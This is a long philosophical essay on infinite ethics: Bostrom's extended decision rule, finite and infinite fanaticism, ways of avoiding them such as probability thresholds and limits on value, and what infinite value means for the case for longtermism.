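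The EDR cannot rank Heaven + Speck above Hell + Lollypop. Infinitely many specks add up to infinite discomfort, and infinitely many licks add up to infinite pleasure, so both worlds score zero at the first step. The second step doesn't help, because neither world is finite. The rule also requires us to give up a certain Heaven + Speck for a lottery with a one-in-a-Graham's-number chance of the lizard's world and Hell + Lollypop otherwise, because the lottery has some chance of infinite good without infinite bad. Carlsmith finds the same result in a view close to Bostrom's and thinks it is worse than fanaticism.

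He adds that the preference for the lizard's world depends on an arbitrary way of matching pleasures with pains. If we match the lizard's happiness with all the happiness in Heaven + Speck, the specks are left over as extra pain. But we can equally match it with just everyone's first moments in heaven, which also more than make up for the specks, and then an eternity of bliss is left over.

If the same people exist in Heaven + Speck and Hell + Lollypop, Heaven + Speck is better by Pareto, since everyone is better off in it. The EDR doesn't take account of this because it depends only on whether the amounts of good and bad are infinite. Suppose also that our descendants could create infinitely many people, with one miserable life for every billion happy ones. This would be quite an attractive achievement, but the EDR would give us little reason to value it, because it would produce infinite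 bad as well as infinite good and so count for nothing at the first step.

### Larger infinities

Some infinite collections are larger than others. There are more points on a line than whole numbers, for example, because we cannot number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every infinite collection there is a larger one. Bostrom notes that we could extend the EDR to give larger infinities priority over smaller ones. A tiny chance of a larger infinity of good would then outweigh the certainty of a heaven of smaller infinite value. Someone who had sacrificed everything finite for that heaven would have to sacrifice it for the chance of the larger infinity, and this could repeat without end.

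This undermines one promising way to make fanaticism less strange. If infinitely many people like you face the same decision, we could evaluate your act together with all of theirs, an approach that Bostrom calls class action. We would then evaluate saving one drowning child as part of saving infinitely many. (The cardinal total would still not change, so we would need another measure, such as hyperreal value.) Your decision is much better evidence about what these people do than about gods or exotic technologies, so ordinary kindness would usually be best even when infinite value is at stake. But if larger infinities take priority, speculative chances of achieving them outweigh saving infinitely many children.

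### Do opposite possibilities cancel out?

Infinite possibilities might cancel out in practice. Perhaps a god will reward us infinitely for giving to charity, but perhaps another god will punish us infinitely for it. If these are equally probable, they don't affect P(∞⁺ | A) − P(∞⁻ | A), and we can decide by finite value alone.

Bostrom replies that the probabilities would have to be exactly equal, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". We base these probabilities on how simple a hypothesis seems, loose analogies, the claims of various authorities and hunches, so they are extremely unlikely to balance exactly. If they don't, the argument makes matters worse, because a mere hunch about which god is more likely then outweighs every finite consideration.

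We might instead say that our probabilities are too vague for us to tell which acts they favor, but then the EDR gives us no guidance. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, warn that if only infinite goods matter and we can't tell how our acts affect them, we may be unable to decide, or almost any act may be permissible.

### Ignoring infinite worlds

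A simpler response is to ignore every possible world that contains infinite value, however probable it is. Bostrom calls this rule "infinity shades". He concedes that it would fit fairly well with our intuitions about what to do, except when our acts are closely and directly connected to infinite value.

But infinity shades can also distort ordinary decisions. Imagine you work for a research council and can fund one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford Group is studying a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge Group is studying one on which it is finite. You think that funding a theory does more good if the theory is true, and the Oxford application is slightly stronger. With infinity shades, you have to leave out every world in which the Oxford theory is true, so you fund Cambridge even if you are 90% sure that Oxford is right.

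We can avoid this by combining infinity shades with the causal approach, which counts only the effects of our acts. We would then ignore only the possibility that we ourselves bring about infinite value. Funding the Oxford Group has finite effects even if the universe is infinite, so we can judge its application on those effects. Bostrom regards this as the only useful combination if the arrangement of value in space and time doesn't matter. It still gives the wrong answer if we can ever create or prevent infinite suffering, and it doesn't prevent finite fanaticism.

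### The case for finite fanaticism

Finite fanaticism is difficult to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on:

| Deal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
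| Years of happy life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | … | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Probability | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | … | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each deal seems better than the last, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. But if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die that night. A similar sequence of deals can start from any finite good and continue down to any positive probability. There are only three possibilities: at some point, no increase in the reward can make up for a tiny drop in probability (Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity); finite fanaticism is true (they call this recklessness); or "better than" is not transitive.

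They argue that timidity has strange implications, though it may seem the obvious choice. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of starting, and will save 1,000 people if it does. We could redesign it to save 10,000 people if it starts, but with a 1% chance of a failure that saves only 999. That looks like a great improvement. The next redesign could save 100,000 normally and 998 if it fails, and so on. After 1,000 such improvements, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. By transitivity, this is better than saving 1,000 with probability 10%, but a timid theory may have to deny that.

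Timidity can also make our choices depend on people we cannot affect. Suppose there is a probability p that n people live in a distant galaxy, and we have two options. The first has a tiny probability q of creating n people here, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. The second creates a trillion times n people here if the galaxy is inhabited, so it succeeds with probability p. If p is a trillion times q, the second option seems much better. But if we count everyone, the first option gives n people with probability p + q, while the second gives n people and a trillion times n more with probability p. Under a timid theory, in some cases like this, the slight drop in probability from p + q to p outweighs the increase in numbers, so the second option is not better.

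*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) uses similar arguments and concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. Wilkinson argues that if we reject it, our ranking of gambles can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and we may fail to rank two gambles even when we know that anything we learned would lead us to the same ranking. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life and on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He accepts that the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

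Wilkinson responds to the charge that this is absurd by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues that we cannot consistently satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

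Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a newer argument that does not rely on a long chain of gambles. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. You can certainly reach the small island, but you have only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose you don't know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be on the small island. If you go to the small island, each has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If you go to the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. Going to the large island is therefore better for everyone. It shouldn't matter which people are on which island, so going to the large island is also better if you do know. In general, with n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, you should go to the large one whenever pm is greater than n, and however small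 p is, this holds if m is large enough.

Even those who think a person may ignore small chances of a benefit can accept this argument, because each person gets a better chance of the same benefit, so nobody has to weigh a larger benefit against a more probable one. But the argument does conflict with ignoring small probabilities when we decide what is best overall.

### From finite goods to infinite ones

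Beckstead and Thomas show that finite fanaticism almost immediately implies infinite fanaticism. Take any certain finite good x and any positive probability p. By finite fanaticism, there is a finite good y such that a probability p of y is better than x. An infinite good is better than y, so a probability p of an infinite good is at least as good as a probability p of y. By transitivity, a probability p of an infinite good is better than x. The argument doesn't assume that we should maximise expected value.

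Infinite fanaticism takes us most of the way to the first step of the EDR if we also assume that an act is better overall when it is better in some cases and no worse in the rest. Suppose act A gives an infinite good with probability p and otherwise nothing, while act B gives the same infinite good with a slightly smaller probability and otherwise a finite good x. Suppose also that whenever B gives the infinite good, A does too. In those cases, the two acts are equally good. In the remaining cases, B gives x for certain, while A still has some chance of the infinite good and so is better by infinite fanaticism. A is therefore better overall, however large x is.

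Kowalczyk's argument is less secure when infinitely many people are involved. Imagine an endless row of people in danger and two ways to help:

| Probability | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First way saves | the first person | the first 2 | the first 4 | … |
| Second way saves | the second person | the next 2 | the next 4 | … |

The first way gives everyone a better chance of survival. But both ways save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, so the two are equally good if it doesn't matter who survives. Kowalczyk's premises therefore contradict each other in this case, much as Pareto and full anonymity do. Jeffrey Russell, discussing similar arguments, suspects that if we have to restrict such principles, something is wrong with the ideas behind them. Kowalczyk replies that it may be indeterminate which principle we should restrict, and that fanaticism is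 true whichever we choose.

His explanation of why we may reasonably hesitate also works only for finite goods. Suppose an expert tells you that a small donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If that probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't be sure that donating is better than saving one life. But if the donation might save infinitely many people, the margin of error matters only if the probability could be zero.

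Finite fanaticism also faces an objection from the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it could give you, and whatever you won, you would want to exchange it for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any fanatical theory, without assuming expected value. They add that a fanatic will probably have to prefer any chance of playing it, however small, to any certain finite good. Infinity shades would not remove this problem, because no outcome of the gamble has infinite value.

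### Ignoring small probabilities

We could avoid both kinds of fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Bostrom objects that if the threshold is low enough for us to worry about nuclear accidents, it is also low enough that we must consider infinite worlds. An infinite universe is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. This shows that a threshold cannot prevent paralysis, but it is not decisive against using one to prevent fanaticism. Fanaticism depends on the probability that our act brings about an infinite good, which may be far smaller than the probability that the universe is infinite.

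The simple version can also make us ignore likely benefits. Suppose we have a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so we would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that ignores only the extremes. If the threshold is one in 100,000, we ignore a prize when the probability of getting that prize or a better one is below that, and we do the same for the worst outcomes. We use these extremes only to break ties.

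This still makes too much depend on the exact threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. The threshold also doesn't rule out long shots. A 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough finite good would still outweigh any certain good, and the same chance of an infinite good would outweigh everything finite.

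### Limiting how much value there can be

Another option is to put an upper limit on value. If even heaven is worth only a million units, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth a millionth of a unit, which we can ignore. An aggregationist can't limit value without giving up her theory. She could instead limit utility, the quantity whose expected value she maximises, but she would face much the same problems.

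Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which ten billion years of happy life bring you very close to the limit. You can choose between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra 10⁸⁰ years add almost nothing, so you should choose the first to avoid one second of misery. A limit also makes the importance of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. In a world that already contains infinite good, positive value would already be at its limit, so creating more happiness would add nothing. We would then face paralysis again, unless we applied the limit to the difference we make instead of to the whole world.

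Someone who is only inclined to believe in an upper limit on value may still have to act like a fanatic. Suppose she is unsure which moral theory is true and handles this uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. If she prefers an option whenever some of the theories she takes seriously favour it and none opposes it, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with every weight positive. If one of those theories has no upper limit, her own utility function will normally have none either. Beckstead and Thomas note that one can see this as an objection to treating moral uncertainty this way. She could instead follow whichever theory she thinks most probable.

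### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to accept infinite fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. It can spend its resources on a finite utopia or on research into creating infinite value. If its members were infinite fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure would make them more confident that the research was hopeless, but they would continue unless they became completely certain.

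Even when fanatics made sensible choices, their reasons would be odd. A fanatic might avoid smoking mainly to live long enough for someone to discover how to give them infinite value, and only secondarily to avoid lung cancer. Some philosophers think consequences like these refute fanaticism. According to Wilkinson, Askell and Beckstead reject moral theories that imply even a weak form of it.

Those who accept fanaticism also need to know which infinite goods to pursue. Suppose one act has a 50% chance of creating a heaven for infinitely many people, and another has a 50.1% chance of creating the lizard's world. If neither act risks infinite harm, the EDR requires us to choose the second act.

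## What infinite value does to the case for longtermism

### Longtermism and the wager

The standard argument for longtermism resembles Pascal's wager, because a small probability of a very large good can outweigh a benefit that is certain. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. If survival would lead to such a future, then lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, saves 10³² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹² (one trillion) lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today.

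But these stakes are finite, so it still matters how small the probability is. If the same project lowered the risk by only 10⁻⁴⁰, it would save a hundred-millionth of a life in expectation, and saving one person now would be better. In Pascal's wager, the answer is the same for any positive probability, because the payoff is infinite.

Longtermists can also draw on evidence. Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that even if we never leave Earth, we could survive for some 500 million years before the Sun makes it too hot for complex life. We have no comparable evidence about whether a particular god rewards belief. However, the evidence about what a particular act will do over such long periods is much weaker, and nobody can measure a change of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction. A longtermist who relies on such figures is closer to Pascal than one with good reason to think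 a project lowers the risk by one in a thousand.

The contrast also depends on the future being finite. If survival brings any chance of an infinite future, the expected number of lives is infinite and the figure of 10³² no longer matters. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Tarsney and Wilkinson ask whether the longtermist argument still holds in that case.

### Ignoring what we cannot predictably affect

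Their defence extends Sum of Differences, which compares outcomes location by location, to risky choices. Let P₁(V(l) = v) be the probability, if we do act 1, that location l has value v. Under the principle that Tarsney and Wilkinson call Sum of Value-Probability Differences, act 1 is better than act 2 if

Σ v × [P₁(V(l) = v) − P₂(V(l) = v)] > 0,

where the sum runs over every location and every possible value. As before, a location that does not exist counts as zero, and the sum must come out the same in whatever order one adds. If it is zero, the acts are equally good.

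Suppose a government can either fund a programme that lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%, or save a million people now. If humanity survives, a trillion more people will live. Infinitely many people also live elsewhere in the universe. As far as we know, each has a 50% chance of a good life (+1) and a 50% chance of a bad one (−1), whatever we do.

| | Number of people | Probability of +1 with the programme | Probability of +1 without it | Contribution to the sum |
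|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | 10¹² | 0.801 | 0.800 | +1,000,000,000 |
| People we could save now | 10⁶ | 0 | 1 | −1,000,000 |
| People elsewhere | infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum is 999,000,000, so the programme is better. We would get the same figure if the people elsewhere did not exist.

We can ignore distant people even if our acts affect them, as long as we can't predict how. Suppose their welfare depends on a coin toss, and one act makes them happy if the coin lands heads while the other makes them happy if it lands tails. They have a 50% chance of being happy either way, so they don't affect the comparison between the acts. This matters because, on some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains forever after the heat death of the universe. Our acts may alter which of these "Boltzmann brains" appear, but we have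 no idea how.

The principle is also fairly uncontroversial. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, every existing proposal for comparing risky acts in infinite worlds implies the principle when combined with Sum of Differences.

*Eternal Futures and Finite Agency* objects that if past, present and future are all equally real, as eternalists believe, it is unclear how we can affect any part of the future. But the principle only compares what is probable if we do one act with what is probable if we do another. Future events can depend on what we do even if they are as real as present ones, just as past events depended on what people did then.

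### Infinite effects that we can predict

If our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations, helping humanity survive slightly raises the probability that infinitely many people will exist. Work on extinction risk can therefore affect this probability, while a choice like what to eat for breakfast probably makes no difference to humanity's chance of survival. So the hardest problems in infinite ethics may arise in the choices that longtermists care about most.

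Some of these choices are still easy. Suppose an act raises the probability of an infinite population, with everyone at +1, from 50% to 51%. Expected value rises by 0.01 at every location, and these gains add up to infinity in any order, so the act is better.

Or suppose an infinite population has a 10% chance of existing whatever we do, and everyone in it would be at either +1 or +2. We can raise the chance that they are all at +2 from 5% to 5.1%, which lowers the chance that they are all at +1 from 5% to 4.9%. This is clearly an improvement, but the sum contains +0.002 and −0.001 for every location, so it depends on the order in which we add the terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring value from a baseline. If we measure from +1, the two terms become +0.001 and 0, and the sum is again infinite in any order.

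Such comparisons, when we can make them, strengthen the case for longtermism, because infinite effects outweigh finite ones and nearly all infinite effects lie in the far future. But they also remove the main difference between longtermism and Pascal's wager. In the table above, the programme is better only because a billion is more than a million. An infinite improvement would still be better if its probability were a trillion times smaller. Longtermists who want this extra support must also accept infinite fanaticism.

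Tarsney and Wilkinson leave three kinds of choice unsolved:

| What our act changes | Example | Changes in people's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an infinite population exists | A population at +1, −1, +1, −1, … becomes 1% more probable | infinitely many of +0.01 and of −0.01 |
| Who belongs to it | One population at +1, −1, +1, −1, … replaces another with different members; each has a 50% chance of existing | infinitely many of +0.5 and of −0.5 |
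| Which values its society has | Welfare of 2, 6, 2, 6, … becomes 1% more probable, and 3, 4, 3, 4, … becomes 1% less probable | infinitely many of −0.01 and of +0.02 |

In all of these, the sum depends on the order of its terms. Full anonymity conflicts with Pareto, though it is the obvious principle for judging acts equally good when only the identities of the people differ.

How often we face such choices depends partly on what the locations are. A future might contain infinitely many humans with good lives and infinitely many animals with bad ones. If the locations are individuals, making this future more probable is good for some and bad for others. If they are regions of space and time, and we don't know which regions will contain humans, the effect may be much the same in every region, which would make it easier to evaluate.

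Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the longtermist argument holds if we can rank these options, but fails if a great many are incomparable. They think that much incomparability would give us good reason to give up the additive theory. We could instead discount the future, give priority to people close to us, count only people who will exist whatever we choose, or ignore small probabilities. Each of these would weaken the case for longtermism, but they find all of them less plausible than the additive theory.

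Switching to average utilitarianism may change less than one would expect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if enough people will exist regardless of what we do, average utilitarianism agrees with a theory that adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below the average of that unaffected population. If that average is low, creating a vast number of happy people is again enormously important.

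### Physical limits on value

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that we cannot bring about infinite value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits how much matter we can reach, and that matter can be arranged in only finitely many ways. They calculate that the space we could reach in the next 100,000 years could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits of information. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for that long, it would become 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger, but the space we can reach grows only with the cube of time.

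They argue that even people who regard one thing as infinitely better than another don't need infinite numbers. Suppose someone would never trade a human life for any number of bananas. If the reachable universe has room for at most M bananas, we can value each banana at 1 and each life at M + 1, and the bananas will never outweigh the life.

This works only when outcomes are certain, because a tiny enough risk to a life could still be worth taking for a banana. To avoid assigning ever larger values, Sandberg and Manheim also set a lower limit on probabilities. They hold that a probability is irrelevant to decisions if it is so low that no evidence the universe could provide would convince us the event had happened.

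Carlsmith agrees that we can probably cause only finite effects. But he replied to Manheim that current physics may be wrong about this, and that any positive probability of infinite effects creates the problem. In an online discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, one reader puts the probability that physics allows infinities above 0.1%. That is vastly higher than the limit Sandberg and Manheim propose, and too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging.

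Sandberg and Manheim concede that they cannot rule this out, but respond that new physics has usually tightened the limits on what can happen. They also argue that we need not maximise expected value here. A common reason to maximise it is that good and bad luck even out over many similar bets, but we can't repeat a bet on which laws of physics are true. This reply creates a problem for longtermists, because humanity's survival is also a bet that we can't repeat. If we may ignore expected value when betting on physics, it is less clear why a tiny cut in extinction risk should count at its full expected value.

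### Choosing for infinitely many people

Even if physics limits what we can cause, our choices may still be evidence about what happens beyond those limits. Carlsmith imagines deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. On evidential decision theory, if infinitely many people very like you face the same choice, you are in effect choosing between saving infinitely many lives and taking infinitely many holidays.

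Carlsmith doesn't think this is a remote possibility. As he understands it, an infinite universe is somewhere between plausible and probable, and his best guess is that some decision theory of this kind is right. Sandberg and Manheim reply that people usually defend such theories by arguing that following them has better consequences. They find it a bit perverse, though not inconsistent, to use these theories against ordinary consequentialism.

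If the evidential view is right, the problem extends to everyday choices. When you and your counterparts all give, infinitely many people live and infinitely many families lose a holiday. The sum of value-probability differences then depends on the order in which we add them, so we can no longer use it to show that saving a life is better than a holiday.

One person acting alone would not change the value density of an infinite universe, which is the average amount of value in a given volume of space and time. Bostrom's class action can get around this by evaluating your act together with those of your counterparts. Suppose every region of a certain vast size contains one person like you, who can either take a holiday worth 1 unit or donate the money and save a life worth 1,000. If they all donate, each region gains a net 999 units and the density rises.

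Bostrom describes two versions of class action. You can ask which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them, or treat all your physical copies as one agent, whom he calls "YOU". He notes that even people who reject evidential decision theory could adopt class action as a moral principle.

The longtermist argument then applies within each region. If every government like ours faces the choice in the first table, the programme still does a thousand times as much good as saving people now, because the number of governments is the same for both options. But Carlsmith doubts that evidential reasoning would leave our priorities unchanged. Our choices may also be evidence about what very different agents will do, which could give us reasons to cooperate with them.

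### Does location matter after all?

Value density, like expansionism (which compares the value inside ever larger regions), depends on how people are arranged in space and time. Longtermists hold that it doesn't matter when someone lives. But if moving happy planets closer together can make the world better, location seems to matter, and a critic might conclude that we may discount the future.

Expansionism gives everyone the same weight and uses their positions only to decide the order in which to add up value, whereas discounting gives later people less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Under expansionism, suppose we can save one person today or one person in a thousand years, and everything else is the same. Every growing region eventually includes both people, and from then on the totals are equal,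 so neither act is better. Carlsmith likewise observes that longtermists mainly need to deny that people matter more when they are closer to us, which expansionism does not imply.

Discounting the future would not solve the original problem either. As Tarsney and Wilkinson point out, discounting makes the total value finite only if there is a limit to how much value exists at any one time, and an infinite space could contain infinitely many people today. In that case we would also have to discount by distance, and a child on another continent would count for less than one next door.

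More generally, Carlsmith argues that we can often ignore who has an experience or where it happens when we compare finite worlds, but that we need such facts to compare infinite ones. For example, someone who counts only experiences can't prefer Heaven + Speck to Hell + Lollypop on the grounds that everyone's life is good in the first and bad in the second.

Carlsmith thinks this ends a "utilitarian dream" of settling every moral question with one simple theory, such as maximising expected pleasure, and accepting whatever it implies. In infinite worlds, even someone willing to accept any implication may get no answer. But he adds that the problem is everyone's, since virtue ethicists would also have to choose between those two worlds if they had the chance.

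### What should we do now?

Bostrom suggests that giving priority to infinite value might not change our behaviour much if we can make what he calls an empirical stabilising assumption. This is a belief about the actual world that makes infinite considerations favour roughly what ordinary morality recommends. He gives two examples:

- **Theological:** God will give everyone eternal life in heaven if humanity's collective moral merit is high enough, and will otherwise end the world.
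- **Naturalistic:** Our descendants may discover how to create infinitely many people, and are more likely to survive and use this power well if we act decently now.

On the naturalistic assumption, we should end hunger and avoid genocide because these acts make a good outcome more probable than the alternatives do, even if a discovery about infinite possibilities is unlikely. The extended decision rule might also require us to prioritize research into those possibilities, but Bostrom thinks we could contribute indirectly by making society fairer, richer and better educated.

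His worry that the reasons for condemning genocide would be fragile applies here too. A defender can answer that genocide is wrong because it kills people, causes wars and destroys opportunities for cooperation, and that infinite value only explains why those effects ultimately matter.

Carlsmith advises us to help humanity reach a wise and technologically advanced future, and to leave these questions to our successors, who will understand them far better. He warns against drastic acts, such as quitting a job preventing pandemics to try to escape a computer simulation, or converting to Catholicism because it seems slightly more probable than other religions.

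Askell takes a similar view in the interview *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She considers the problem important but not urgent. In her view, we should make sure people can work on it later, and meanwhile not act as if any one ethical theory were certainly true. She also thinks we may undervalue experiments that would teach us how to do good.

This advice is suspiciously convenient for people who already wanted to reduce extinction risk and do more research. If infinite value matters so much, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it left their plans almost unchanged. Bostrom rejects the idea that infinite possibilities cancel out, because that would take a near miracle, and we can raise a similar doubt about his own stabilising assumptions.

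The best reply is that we don't yet know which infinite goods to pursue, or how, so we have reason to keep our options open. Someone who hasn't decided where to live can still sensibly save money. Survival and knowledge would help with almost any aim, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas converting to a religion because it has a slight chance of being true helps only if it is true.

Some of this advice also differs from what many longtermists believed before. Total utilitarians often value a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling a billion galaxies as much as the certainty of controlling one. Carlsmith suspects that the value of infinite projects may not grow in proportion to the resources we put into them, in which case certain control of one galaxy could be much better.

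However, this reply supports survival only if we think that our descendants are more likely to create infinite happiness than infinite suffering, or if we can rank worlds that contain both. People who could create one could probably create the other, and survival makes both more probable. This gives us more reason to improve the values and judgement of future people than to increase their number.
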